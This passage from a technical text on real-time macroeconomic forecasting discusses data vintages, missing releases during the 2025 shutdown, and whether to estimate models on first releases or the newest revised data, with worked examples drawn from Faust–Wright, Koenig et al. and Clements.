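A second option is to *shift* each series down until its newest value sits in the last row, so that the model uses every published figure. But on 11 November 2025 the last row would have combined November bond yields with September prices and August employment, so a method that looks for movements common to all series would have compared different months. The shifts also have to be the same throughout the sample. Coefficients estimated when payrolls were one month old would no longer fit if payrolls were three months old, so the researcher has to refit the model with the delays in force at each forecast origin.

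Dropping the slow series leaves a complete table but loses any information they contribute. Cutting every series at the last month they have in common is also safe but wastes the newest data. In the example, a cut at August would discard the September price index and more than two months of bond yields.

A *state-space model* estimates the missing values. It treats the published series as noisy readings of a few hidden factors, such as the overall pace of activity, and a procedure called the Kalman filter updates its estimate of the factors with whatever figures exist. Suppose that, before any data for September arrive, the model expects the activity factor to be 0 with a variance of 1. Standardized payroll growth equals the factor plus noise with a variance of 0.5, and comes in at 1.5. The new estimate of the factor is

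1.5 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 1.0,

and its variance falls from 1 to 0.33. If industrial production usually moves by 0.8 for each unit of the factor, the model fills its missing September value with 0.8. If payrolls are missing too, the estimate stays at 0.

The Philadelphia Fed publishes a business conditions index of this type. *Methodology for the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Business Conditions Index* (Doelp and Stark, 2025) explains that the index combines high-frequency and low-frequency series and that the bank updates it as new or revised figures come out. The method's drawbacks are that it depends on stable relationships between the series and has many more parameters to estimate. The researcher must also rerun it at every forecast origin, because a single run over the full sample would let later months influence the estimates for earlier ones, even if the underlying figures came from the right vintages.

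Some neural networks, including *MACROCAST*, leave the gap open and substitute a learned code that means "missing". 

### Growth rates within one vintage

Step 4 of the algorithm calculates growth rates only after selecting a vintage, because both values have to come from the same column of the data triangle. Suppose that in the current vintage, real GDP is 22,440 now and was 22,000 a year ago, so growth is 22,440/22,000 − 1, or 2.0 percent. In an older vintage, which uses the prices of an earlier base year, the year-ago figure is 20,000. A program that uses this older figure would wrongly calculate growth as 22,440/20,000 − 1, or 12.2 percent.

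If the new vintage multiplies old values by k, the mixed calculation gives (1 + g)k − 1 instead of the true growth rate g. In the example, k is 1.1 and g is 2 percent, so the result is 1.02 × 1.1 − 1, or 12.2 percent.

An error of this size is easy to notice, but ordinary revisions cause smaller ones that may go unnoticed. In the GDP triangle, the first release for the second quarter of 2014 was 15,985.7, and the first-quarter figure in the same vintage was 15,831.7, which gives annualized growth of 3.9 percent. The first release for the first quarter had been 15,946.6. Dividing the second quarter's first release by the first quarter's gives a plausible but incorrect growth rate of only 1.0 percent.

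The *Real-Time Vintages* guide for the forecasting package macroforecast says that the software warns users who ask it to forecast changes or growth rates from revised data. The guide advises them to transform the series inside each snapshot first. The means and standard deviations that many machine-learning models use to rescale their inputs also need to be computed inside each snapshot.

### Hindsight that survives correct data

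Even in a vintage test, researchers usually decide how to prepare the data once, today, and apply the decision to every past date.

Large panels come with a *transformation code* for each series, which indicates whether to use its level, change or growth rate. In *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset* (2009), a study of Federal Reserve forecasts, Faust and Wright gave each of about 110 series one transformation and kept it for forecasts made from 1980 to 2000.

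Their results show how much such a choice can matter. They ran a model with a few summary factors twice, once on the target itself and once on its quarterly change. Using the change cut the RMSFE from 1.57 points to 1.27 for inflation in the GDP price index three quarters ahead, but raised it from 2.69 to 3.47 for output growth five quarters ahead. A forecaster in 1980 did not have these results, so a researcher who uses them to pick the better version for each target is using hindsight, even with the correct data vintages.

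Designing a model with hindsight does not always make its forecasts much more accurate. Faust and Wright also tested Stock and Watson's 2007 inflation model, which lets the size of lasting shocks vary over time. Stock and Watson designed it knowing that these shocks had been large in the early 1980s and smaller afterwards. But three quarters ahead, the model's RMSFE was 1.29 points, hardly better than the 1.32 of a four-lag autoregression.

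Outlier rules can also rely on data that a forecaster would not yet have had. A common rule deletes any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median of the series. If the researcher calculates the median and the range over the whole sample, data from the 2020s help decide which values from the 1970s count as outliers. Applying the rule separately at each origin, to that origin's vintage only, solves this problem. Even then, a forecaster at the first origin after the collapse of April 2020 had to decide whether to delete the newest and most important observation in the panel.

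The list of series is harder to fix. Today's panels contain the series that agencies still publish and economists still find useful. When Croushore and Stark presented the Philadelphia Fed's real-time data set in 2000, four of its 23 variables measured bank reserves and the monetary base. The Federal Reserve stopped publishing the versions used in the data set in July 2013. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set*, the method of adjusting them for changes in reserve requirements had stopped working because banks had held large excess reserves since 2008. A forecaster in 1985 would probably have included reserves in a large panel, but a researcher who starts from a current list will miss them.

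Faust and Wright avoided part of this problem by building each panel from the database that Fed staff were using at the time. The panels contained 47 to 80 series, with an average of 67. They included total reserves until the end of 1992 and nonborrowed reserves until the end of 1995, shortly before the staff adopted a new model. Faust and Wright still required every series to reach back to 1960, which favours long-established ones.

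They also found that factor models forecast inflation considerably better with a later panel of 135 series than with their own, even when both contained revised data. They suggest that revisions are not the main reason for the difference, and that factor methods may extract information more effectively from the larger panel. But Stock and Watson compiled that panel in 2005, and may have known by then which series had been informative. Separating the two explanations would require a list of series drawn up before the test period.

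BLS re-estimates its seasonal factors every year, so a researcher who divides unadjusted prices by today's factors uses information that forecasters did not have. Using the vintage of the adjusted series avoids this problem, as does rerunning the adjustment program at each forecast origin. But correct vintages can have flaws that later revisions remove. Faust and Wright noticed strong seasonal patterns in many vintages of GDP price inflation, although BEA had already adjusted the figures. When they added seasonal terms to their models to account for these patterns, the forecast errors nearly always grew.

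### Matching a rival's cut-off date

Models are often compared with human forecasters, who had their own information set. In the US, the usual benchmarks are the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that the Philadelphia Fed has run since 1990, and the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff.

The Philadelphia Fed sends out its survey questionnaire on the day BEA publishes its advance GDP estimate and sets a deadline about ten days later, according to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. BLS almost always publishes its jobs report between those dates. In an ordinary November, panelists therefore know third-quarter GDP and October employment, but usually not October consumer prices. A model has less information than the panelists if it uses only data published by the end of October, and more if it uses data published through the end of November.

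The bank records the deadlines but not the dates on which individual panelists replied. Most reply in the last few days. A researcher can run the model twice, once with the data available on the questionnaire date and once with the data available on the deadline. If the model is more accurate than the panel only with the deadline data, the extra week of data may explain the result.

The Philadelphia Fed's mid-quarter vintages are dated close to the survey deadline but do not match it exactly. Since 2005 the deadline has usually fallen in the second week of the quarter's middle month, according to the bank's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021). A price index published on the 13th, after the deadline, would be in the vintage for the 15th but too late for the panelists to use. The bank is not certain of the timing of surveys before 1990, when other organizations ran them.

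Revisions can also distort the growth rates the survey implies. Many panelists forecast levels, and the bank converts them into growth. Suppose the questionnaire shows payroll employment of 159.5 million, and BLS then lowers it to 159.3 million before the deadline. A panelist who forecasts 159.45 million expects a gain of 150,000 jobs, but the forecast looks like a loss of 50,000 when measured against the questionnaire. For the Livingston Survey, a twice-yearly poll it also runs, the bank publishes a separate file of GDP figures that includes BEA's revisions between questionnaire and deadline, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Historical Data* page.

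Fed staff forecasts are harder to match because they do not follow a quarterly calendar. The staff prepared the *Greenbook*, which contained their forecasts, a few days before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. In 1991, the Greenbooks of 8 May and 26 June both contained forecasts of growth for the second quarter, which was under way. A vintage from 15 May could include figures published in the week after the first forecast, and would lack those published in the six weeks before the second.

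Faust and Wright took their historical data from the Fed's own archive. The staff had saved the database of their economic model on the day they published each Greenbook, so the data and the forecasts had the same date. Faust and Wright extracted 145 of these vintages, from March 1980 to December 2000, and compared the staff's forecasts with those of ten statistical methods.

Faust and Wright suspected that the Federal Reserve staff's main advantage was a better picture of the present. Staff members reproduce much of BEA's calculation before BEA publishes, and they can allow for strikes and hurricanes. To test this, Faust and Wright added the staff's own estimates for recent and current quarters to the historical data and started the statistical models' forecasts from there. The table shows some of the resulting RMSFEs, in percentage points, for an autoregression with four lags.

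| Target and horizon | Fed staff | AR, data to previous quarter | AR, plus staff estimate of current quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, current quarter | 2.17 | 2.77 | |
| Output growth, one quarter ahead | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.66 |
| Output growth, four quarters ahead | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.66 |
| GDP price inflation, current quarter | 0.81 | 1.09 | |
| GDP price inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.84 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
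| GDP price inflation, four quarters ahead | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.41 |

For output growth, the staff's forecasts were clearly more accurate only in the current quarter. From the next quarter on, a simple autoregression did about as well, and no other statistical method clearly beat the autoregression once it had the staff's estimate for the current quarter. For inflation, the staff remained more accurate. Even when the autoregression started from the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters, its error four quarters ahead was 1.23 points, compared with 1.06 for the staff.

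When one forecaster's advantage in predicting output lies in the current quarter, a few weeks of extra data can easily be mistaken for skill. For inflation, better timing would not have closed the gap between forecasters.

Even this synchronized comparison did not give both sides the same usable information. The statistical models used quarterly data through the previous quarter, but BLS publishes consumer prices monthly, and one or two months of the current quarter were already public by the date of some Greenbooks. This probably explains part of the staff's large lead in forecasting current-quarter consumer price inflation, where their RMSFE was 0.82 points and the autoregression's was 1.75. A model that used monthly data would make the comparison at that horizon fairer.

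Faust and Wright left private forecasters out of the comparison, partly because private forecasts are made on different dates from the Greenbook's. They also note that the Greenbook staff assumed a hypothetical path for interest rates rather than predicting one. Forecasts from a model that predicts interest rates freely are therefore not quite comparable with the Greenbook's, even if both use the same data.

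### Releases that came late or never

The shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 delayed some statistics. BLS had already processed its September jobs figures but could not publish them on 3 October as planned, according to PERC's *Shutdown Stall* (2025). It later rescheduled them for 20 November, as GlobeSt's *With Key Government Data Delayed the Economy Loses Its Compass* (2025) reported. September industrial production moved to 3 December, according to the calendar reprinted in TradingView's *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown*.

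The as-of rule handles late releases correctly if the archive records the actual publication date. The interval for September employment then begins on 20 November, so a forecast with an origin of 11 November excludes that figure. Errors can arise when archives or scripts assign dates from the normal calendar.

Other figures will never exist, including the October 2025 unemployment rate and most consumer price indexes for that month. BLS did not collect the prices for those indexes, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. O'Trakoun's *Phantom Figures* (2025) calls the gaps in these series historically unprecedented.

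FRED leaves such gaps blank and does not estimate the missing value, according to The FRED Blog's *A blank space* (2026), while the BLS data service returns a dash. A program written to read only numbers may stop at either, or may delete the row without warning. If the row is deleted, November directly follows September, and the "monthly" inflation rate calculated for November covers two months.

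The data provider Macrobond (2025) calculated its own proxy figures during the shutdown. After the shutdown ended, the company said it would replace them with official values and adjust its vintage data to include the newly released history. Researchers who use such an archive should check that it still shows what users could see in October and November.

During an earlier shutdown, in December 1995, the Census Bureau did not publish its usual report on housing starts. The Philadelphia Fed's archive now correctly fills that vintage with the November figures, the latest that forecasters had. But the bank made this correction only in September 2006, so studies that used the file before then worked with different numbers. Recording an archive's download date is therefore useful even when its vintages are supposed to be fixed.

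The shutdown also left survey forecasters with less data. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026* (2025) reports that panelists answering the Survey of Professional Forecasters by 11 November 2025 had no third-quarter figures for most variables and supplied their own projections. A program that reads the survey file's previous-quarter values as published data would misread these projections. For a fair comparison, a model must also forecast those variables from data ending in the second quarter.

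Missing prices affected later months. For October, BLS reused September prices and, for rents, those from April. It warns that this understates inflation when prices are generally rising. The error in rents is not corrected until April 2026. BLS surveys each group of homes every six months and takes the sixth root of the change as the monthly rate. For the group due in April 2026, the last actual rents were a year old. If rents rise 0.25 percent a month, the formula gives about 0.5 percent for that month, twice the true rate.

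BLS announced this in advance, so a forecaster in March 2026 could have allowed for it. A statistical model fitted on the vintage alone could not, because the information was in a notice and not in the data. The Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcasting model had a similar gap because it needs monthly rates that BLS did not publish. *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains that the Cleveland Fed used its own nowcasting to generate a rate for October. A researcher who tests a model on this period also has to choose how to fill the gap, using only what was public at each forecast origin. BLS's own seasonal adjustment does not meet that condition, because it fills the October gap with the geometric mean of the September and November indexes, and BLS did not publish the November index until 18 December.

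## Which data vintages to estimate a model on

The as-of rule determines which figures are available at a forecast origin, but not which of them to estimate the model on. On 15 November 2014, a forecaster could use the 2014Q4 column of the GDP triangle and every earlier column. Most forecasters use *end-of-sample estimation*, fitting their model on the newest column alone because it has the best available estimate for every past quarter.

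As the GDP triangle shows, the newest column mixes figures at different stages of revision. In a sample of several decades, most figures have been heavily revised, so the fitted coefficients describe how revised figures relate to each other. But the forecaster then puts the last one or two values into the equation, and these have barely been revised. Clements and Galvão quote the economists Kishor and Koenig, who criticize estimating an equation on one kind of data and then applying it to another.

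For each past quarter, *real-time-vintage estimation* uses the predictor values a forecaster would have had at the time. The table shows both sets of data for a regression of GDP growth on the previous quarter's growth, fitted in November 2014. All growth rates are annualized percentages from the GDP triangle.

| Quarter | Previous quarter's growth, as known at the time | Previous quarter's growth, 2014Q4 vintage | Growth, first release | Growth, 2014Q4 vintage |
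|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013Q3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 2013Q4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 2014Q1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| 2014Q2 | 0.1 | −2.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 2014Q3 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

End-of-sample estimation uses the two columns from the 2014Q4 vintage, and real-time-vintage estimation uses the other two. To forecast the fourth quarter of 2014, the forecaster multiplies the coefficient by the newest growth figure, 3.5 percent, which is a first release. Every predictor in the real-time-vintage sample is also a first release.

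### The argument for real-time vintages

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, compare three regressions:

- first releases of the outcome on real-time predictors, which they prefer
- the newest vintage of the outcome on real-time predictors
- the newest vintage on both sides, which is end-of-sample estimation

Let x be the predictors as they stood at the forecast origin, and y the true value of the outcome. The forecaster wants the coefficient a in

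y = a × x + w,

where w is everything the forecaster could not know. The forecast will be a times the newest x, measured just as early, so this is the relationship that matters.

Nobody observes y in time to estimate this equation directly. Koenig and colleagues therefore assume that the agency's first release F is efficient, meaning that nobody could have predicted the later revision ν = y − F when F came out. (In the terms used above, all revisions are news.) Subtracting ν from both sides gives

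F = a × x + (w − ν).

Since x was public when F came out, it has no correlation with ν, and regressing F on x gives an unbiased estimate of a. The estimate is also more precise than one from the true values would be. The error w − ν equals F − a × x, which the agency could have calculated at the time, so it has no correlation with ν either. It follows that

Var(w) = Var(w − ν) + Var(ν),

and the regression on first releases has the smaller error variance. For this reason Koenig and colleagues recommend first releases for fitting even when the forecaster wants to predict the revised figure. For estimating a, the revisions are only random disturbance.

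Using the newest vintage of the outcome with real-time predictors still gives an unbiased estimate, but it adds the revisions to the regression's error term. This reduces forecast accuracy more in small samples. For a model with one predictor and revisions about as large as those to GDP, Koenig and colleagues calculate that using first releases instead lowers the expected squared forecast error by 6.5 percent with 20 observations but by only 0.7 percent with 200.

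End-of-sample estimation causes a different problem, which a longer sample does not fix. Its predictors are x + ξ, where ξ is the revisions to the predictors since the forecast origin, and these revisions may be correlated with the revisions to the outcome. Suppose that early payroll figures did not help predict GDP growth, but that the two agencies tended to revise both series in the same direction. If early payroll growth has a variance of 4, its revisions a variance of 1, and the two sets of revisions a covariance of 0.5, the estimated slope on revised data is 0.5/(4 + 1) = 0.1, when the correct slope is zero. A payroll figure 3 points above average would then wrongly raise the GDP forecast by 0.3 points.

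### If first releases are not efficient

The argument for estimating on first releases assumes that revisions can't be predicted from the data available at the time. If BEA's first estimates were systematically too low whenever payrolls grew fast, a model fitted on first releases would forecast revised GDP too low in those periods. Regressing the latest vintage of GDP on real-time predictors would capture the predictable part of the revision. This problem doesn't affect a forecaster who only wants to predict the first release.

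Koenig and colleagues tested the assumption by regressing GDP revisions on their predictors, which were monthly changes in employment, industrial production and retail sales. The predictors did not explain the revisions (P = 0.448). When they added the first GDP release, the P value fell to 0.055, just above the usual threshold for rejecting efficiency. With 71 quarters and 15 predictors, such a test could easily miss moderate inefficiency, and there is a hint of it in the coefficients. If the assumption held exactly, the choice of GDP vintage would affect the coefficients only by chance, but the employment coefficients sum to 0.29 with first releases and 0.49 with the newest vintage.

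Their more practical defence is that people rarely try to second-guess official figures on the day of release, which suggests that there is little to gain from doing so. However, Clements and Galvão (2015), in *Predicting Early Data Revisions to US GDP*, report that models with monthly indicators and daily stock returns predict the revision in the third GDP estimate better than surveys do. A small predictable part of the revision does not overturn the case for first releases, because in a short sample the extra precision can outweigh the bias.

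Changes in definition are harder to handle, because first releases from 1985 and 2005 measure somewhat different things. If a new method shifts the coefficients, Koenig and colleagues suggest adding dummy variables that let the equation change at that date. They treated the 1996 switch to chain-weighted GDP like any other revision, without adding dummies.

### One lag and a noisy first release

An autoregression with one lag shows the size of these effects. Clements assumes that the first release is subject to a single revision, which reveals the true value. Suppose true growth, measured from its average, has a variance of 4 and follows

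growth = 0.8 × previous growth + shock.

The shocks then have a variance of 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44. Suppose also that each first release equals true growth plus a measurement error with a variance of 1, so that all revisions are noise.

In end-of-sample estimation every observation except the last is a true value, so with a long sample the estimated coefficient is 0.8. But the forecaster multiplies it by a first release, which is partly error. The best coefficient on a noisy predictor is smaller:

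0.8 × Var(y) / [Var(y) + Var(noise)] = 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64.

Real-time-vintage estimation finds this value because it regresses first releases on first releases, and the errors in two successive releases are unrelated.

The forecaster's target is the next first release. With a coefficient of 0.8, the expected squared error is the variance of the shock, plus the variance of the measurement error in the target, plus 0.8² times the variance of the measurement error in the predictor.

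1.44 + 1 + 0.64 = 3.08

With 0.64 it is the variance of the first release less the part the forecast explains.

5 − 0.64² × 5 = 2.95

The RMSFE falls by about 2 percent, a modest gain given that measurement error makes up a fifth of the variance of the first release.

Adding a second lag lowers the expected squared error further, to 2.82. When the agency first releases the figure for one quarter, it has already corrected the figure for the quarter before, and that corrected figure helps to show how much of the new release is error. The best forecast is 0.47 times the first release plus 0.26 times the corrected earlier figure. Real-time-vintage estimation with two lags would find these weights, but end-of-sample estimation would not, because the second lag has a coefficient of zero in revised data. Clements notes that the best number of lags can differ between the two methods, so a lag length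 chosen on the newest vintage may be wrong for a model fitted on real-time vintages.

If revisions are news, end-of-sample estimation finds the best coefficient for a model with one lag. According to Clements and Galvão, this isn't true for models with two or more lags.

### Prediction intervals

A forecaster usually needs a range as well as a single number. The standard method assumes that future errors will have the same spread as the model's errors on the data it was fitted on. For a 90 percent interval, it adds and subtracts 1.645 standard deviations.

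In the example with noise, end-of-sample estimation fits true values to true values and gives an error variance of 1.44, so the 90 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.97 points. But the forecast errors have a variance of 3.08, so the interval contains the next first release only about 74 percent of the time. Real-time-vintage estimation gives an in-sample error variance of 2.95, which is also the variance of its forecast errors, so its interval has the right coverage.

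News has the opposite effect on forecasts of the first release. In an example with the same total shock variance of 1.44, the agency knows a part with a variance of 0.44 when it publishes the first release and learns the rest, with a variance of 1, afterwards. The newest vintage contains both parts, so the errors in the sample again have a variance of 1.44. But the next first release will not yet contain its own late news. The forecast therefore misses only the part with a variance of 0.44 and the late news missing from the predictor, whose variance the coefficient of 0.8 shrinks from 1 to 0.64. The forecast error variance is 1.08, so an interval based on the sample errors is too wide.

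The table adds the results for a forecaster who wants to predict the revised value.

| Revisions | Target | Error variance in the sample | Variance of forecast errors | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | First release | 1.44 | 3.08 | 74% |
| Noise | Revised value | 1.44 | 2.08 | 83% |
| News | First release | 1.44 | 1.08 | 94% |
| News | Revised value | 1.44 | 2.08 | 83% |

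The interval is too narrow for the revised value in both cases, because the forecast starts from an early figure that differs from the revised one. A longer sample does not remove these gaps. With several lags and a very persistent series, the interval can be too narrow even for a first release when revisions are news.

Real-time-vintage estimation can also target a revised value. The outcome in each row is then a later release, and the sample must end early enough for that release to exist. Waiting for all three annual revisions of US national accounts data would mean dropping about the last three and a half years of observations, so Clements used the value from the third quarterly vintage as a compromise.

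He tested both methods on 25 US series, with forecasts for 58 quarters between 1996 and 2011. Each model had two lags and used data from no earlier than 1984. For first releases, real-time vintages brought coverage closer to the nominal level for 18 of the 25 series with 90 percent intervals, and for 21 with 75 percent intervals. The coverage errors went in the predicted directions. For imports, whose revisions are mostly noise by one of his tests but not by the other, the 90 percent interval covered 72 percent of outcomes with end-of-sample estimation and 84 percent with real-time vintages. For wages and salaries, whose revisions look like news, it covered 98 and 90 percent. But for GDP growth it covered 93 and 86 percent, so end-of-sample estimation was slightly closer.

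When Clements scored the forecasts against fully revised data, the advantage of real-time vintages largely disappeared, and they gave the better 90 percent interval for only 11 series. He had tuned the method to the third quarterly release, not the final figure. In his simulations, even a correctly tuned version needed long samples. With 15 observations, its 90 percent intervals covered 66 percent of outcomes, compared with 81 percent for end-of-sample estimation. *Data Revisions and Real-time Probabilistic Forecasting of Macroeconomic Variables* extends the method to full probability forecasts for series whose volatility changes over time.

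### The GDP experiment

Koenig and colleagues tested their argument by estimating GDP growth for a quarter that had just ended, a task many professional forecasters face. Their equation has a constant and 15 coefficients, one for each of the last five monthly changes in payroll employment, industrial production and inflation-adjusted retail sales. They fitted it on data starting in 1980 and refitted it every quarter to make 32 forecasts, from the first quarter of 1990 to the last quarter of 1997. They scored the forecasts against GDP growth as published in January 1999 and compared them mainly with the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast in a monthly survey of private forecasters.

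| Forecast | Outcome used in fitting | Predictors used in fitting | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator model, real-time vintages | First release | As known at each date | 1.40 |
| Blue Chip consensus | | | 1.48 |
| Indicator model, first releases only | First release | First release of each month | 1.59 |
| Indicator model, newest outcome | Newest vintage | As known at each date | 1.62 |
| Indicator model, end-of-sample | Newest vintage | Newest vintage | 1.71 |
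| Indicator model, latest-data test | January 1999 vintage | January 1999 vintage | 1.86 |
| Autoregression | | | 2.15 |

Using real-time vintages cut the error of the usual method by 18 percent. Matching the vintages of the predictors lowered it from 1.71 to 1.62, and replacing the newest GDP figures with first releases lowered it further to 1.40. The second reduction is far larger than the single-predictor calculation would suggest. This model estimates 16 parameters from as few as 40 quarters, so any gain in precision reduces its error much more.

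Estimating the model only on first releases raised the error to 1.59, because this discards revisions to earlier months that the forecaster already knew about. The method is appealing because it needs only one number per month.

The latest-data test gave a fair idea of how the usual method, end-of-sample estimation, would perform in real time. Its RMSFE of 1.86 was 9 percent above that method's 1.71, but a third above the better method's 1.40. A researcher who relied on the test would have concluded that the indicator model was much worse than the Blue Chip consensus and might have abandoned a model that was about as good. Koenig and colleagues conclude that a vintage test is probably not worth the trouble for someone who only considers end-of-sample estimation.

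The comparison with Blue Chip is less secure. Koenig and colleagues took their data from the middle of the month after each quarter, about two weeks before the first GDP release, while the Blue Chip forecasts appeared about three weeks before it. The panel therefore lacked about a week of data, and industrial production for the quarter's last month normally comes out around the middle of the month. That could explain a gap of 0.08 points, but not the differences between the estimation methods, which all used the same information at each forecast origin. With only one or two months of data from the current quarter, the model's errors grew but the methods kept their order. They also kept it when the forecasts were evaluated against early GDP releases.

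They also checked whether each forecast contained information that the other lacked. The Blue Chip forecasts did not help predict the indicator model's errors. The model's forecasts helped predict Blue Chip's errors with real-time vintages (P = 0.043), but not significantly with end-of-sample estimation (P = 0.106). The sample covers 32 quarters and one recession, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

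### Later tests

Gains in later studies were smaller. Clements and Galvão (2013), in *Real-Time Forecasting of Inflation and Output Growth with Autoregressive Models*, found that estimating on lightly revised data cut the RMSFE by 2 to 4 percent for autoregressions and by 8 percent for models with other predictors. The example with one noisy release produces about the same gain as they found for autoregressions.

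The 25-series study found that real-time vintages gave almost no gain in point forecasts of first releases. For an autoregression, they cut the RMSFE by 5 percent for GDP growth and by 22 percent for wages and salaries. They made no difference for consumer price inflation as measured in the national accounts, and they raised the RMSFE by 7 percent for consumer spending, 13 percent for the income of business owners and 32 percent for dividends. Adding a second series as a predictor did not help. For GDP growth, the effect of real-time vintages ranged from a 10 percent advantage to a 9 percent disadvantage, depending on which of the 24 possible predictors was added. Clements concludes that the method matters more for the width of intervals than for point forecasts.

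The contrast with the 8 percent gain suggests that results for output and inflation do not carry over to other series. The method is estimated on early releases, and for some series their quality or definition may have changed too much over the years. A longer sample does not solve that problem, since it adds even older releases.

A recent test of intervals also had mixed results. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, forecast whether US inflation was speeding up or slowing, as measured after the next annual revision, for months from 2022 to 2025. A benchmark based on Clements's method, with 90 percent intervals, covered 44 of 46 outcomes for consumer prices. For the personal consumption expenditures price index without food and energy (core PCE), it covered only 12 of 21 and missed three by more than half a percentage point. Kuang's own method covered 18 of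 those 21. It starts from the Cleveland Fed's nowcast of the first release and adds a separate estimate of how agencies revise such figures.

Separating the two steps lets the forecaster learn from old revisions even where no old forecast exists. At the median forecast date for PCE, Kuang had 258 past revisions to learn from, but only 49 months with both a forecast and a completed revision. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimation method, because the benchmark had to produce its own inflation forecasts without the nowcast. The 21 months of overlapping inflation rates also contain much less information than 21 independent outcomes would.

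Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, fitted eight models of US inflation with real-time predictors and again with fully revised ones. The revised-data version is a latest-data test, not end-of-sample estimation, so the study only shows whether vintages matter at all. They hardly affected accuracy, which is unsurprising for a target that BLS barely revises. They did affect how one model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), used its inputs. It relied heavily on PCE inflation when trained on revised data but made almost no use of it when trained on real-time data. Agyekum and Obese take this as a sign of hindsight in the revised data.

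Their revision figures suggest another explanation, that they calculated growth rates across vintages with different base years. They report revisions to year-over-year PCE inflation with a standard deviation of 3.2 points and revisions to annual GDP growth of up to 15.1 points, far more than routine revisions produce. A later base year lowers a price index and raises real GDP, so this error would make real-time inflation too low and real-time GDP growth too high. That fits their average revisions, which were up for PCE inflation and down for GDP growth. If the predictors contain the same error, the random forest ignored real-time PCE inflation because the numbers were wrong.

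### Modelling the revisions

An alternative to real-time-vintage estimation, which avoids the problem of revisions without describing them, is to model the revisions explicitly. Kishor and Koenig fit the forecasting equation only on data old enough to be fully revised. They then use a second set of equations to estimate what the recent figures will become after revision, and forecast from those estimates.

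With the numbers from the noise example, suppose the agency's first release for the latest quarter is 3 points above average, and the corrected figure for the quarter before is 1 point above. The equation predicts 0.8 for the latest quarter. The shock has a variance of 1.44 and the measurement error a variance of 1, so the new release gets a weight of 1.44/2.44 = 0.59. The estimate of true growth is

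0.8 + 0.59 × (3 − 0.8) = 2.1,

and the forecast for the next quarter is 0.8 × 2.1, or about 1.7. End-of-sample estimation would give 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Real-time-vintage estimation with two lags gives 0.47 × 3 + 0.26 × 1, which is also about 1.7. In this simple case the two approaches are equivalent, and the regression is much easier to run.

*Vintage-based vector autoregressions* treat successive releases as separate variables. One vintage might supply growth figures for the last 14 quarters, some just published and others that have been through three annual revisions. The model regresses all 14 on the 14 figures in the previous vintage. One equation forecasts the next first release, and the other 13 forecast revisions to figures already published. With one lag, the equation for the first release is the same regression as real-time-vintage estimation of an autoregression with 14 lags.

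The system has 14 equations with 15 coefficients each, 210 in all. Researchers can reduce this number by assuming that revisions become unpredictable after the first one or two, or by using Bayesian methods that pull the coefficients towards simple values.

These models are most useful for forecasting revised values. In the survey by Clements and Galvão, a vintage-based autoregression predicted revised GDP growth and inflation more accurately than the Kishor–Koenig model. Such models can also give policymakers better estimates of how far output and inflation are from trend. Clements and Galvão (2012), in *Improving Real-Time Estimates of Output and Inflation Gaps With Multiple-Vintage Models*, did this by using them to predict the revised values of figures already published.

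For forecasts of first releases, the more elaborate models did no better than real-time-vintage estimation. Clements and Galvão (2013) also simulated data from the elaborate models. Even then, the model that generated the data needed a fairly large sample to beat the simpler regressions, because it had so many coefficients to estimate.

### How far back the vintages go

End-of-sample estimation needs long histories for each forecast origin, while real-time-vintage estimation needs only a short piece of each vintage. For their GDP experiment, Koenig and colleagues needed five months of each indicator per quarter, which they could find in back issues of government publications. With a handful of predictors, real-time-vintage estimation may therefore be easier to set up as well as better.

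With a large panel, end-of-sample estimation allows a longer test period. Each row of a real-time-vintage sample needs its own vintage, so for FRED-MD the sample cannot begin before August 1999. If a model needs ten years of rows before its first forecast, the test begins in the second half of 2009, after the financial crisis recession, and 2020 is the only recession it covers. End-of-sample estimation could start forecasting in August 1999 with forty years of history.

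A researcher could fill the earlier rows from the August 1999 vintage without look-ahead bias, but this puts heavily revised predictors back into the sample. Whether the extra decades are worth it depends on how much agencies revise the series in the panel. Filling the earlier rows does no harm for interest rates and very little for consumer prices. For payrolls and the components of GDP, it creates the mix of heavily revised and real-time data that real-time-vintage estimation is meant to avoid.

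## Which published figure counts as the outcome

Suppose a forecaster predicted that US employers would add 100,000 jobs in June 2025. Because the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised that month's figure, the size and direction of the forecast error depend on which published figure the evaluator uses.

| Outcome | Figure for June 2025 | Forecast of +100,000 was |
|---|---|---|
| First release | +147,000 | 47,000 too low |
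| Third release | −13,000 | 113,000 too high |
| Value in force 180 days after the first release | −13,000 | 113,000 too high |
| Last value before the annual benchmark | −13,000 | 113,000 too high |
| Latest value | −20,000 | 120,000 too high |

### Five kinds of outcome

The *first release* suits anyone who acts on the announcement, such as a bond trader. Koenig and colleagues add that early figures are the most likely to affect what households and businesses do next. But the first release is based on the least information, and for some statistics it is hard to define. For example, BEA publishes corporate profits a month or two after its first estimate of GDP, so Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, had to start with the third GDP release when he studied forecasts of profits as a share of GDP.

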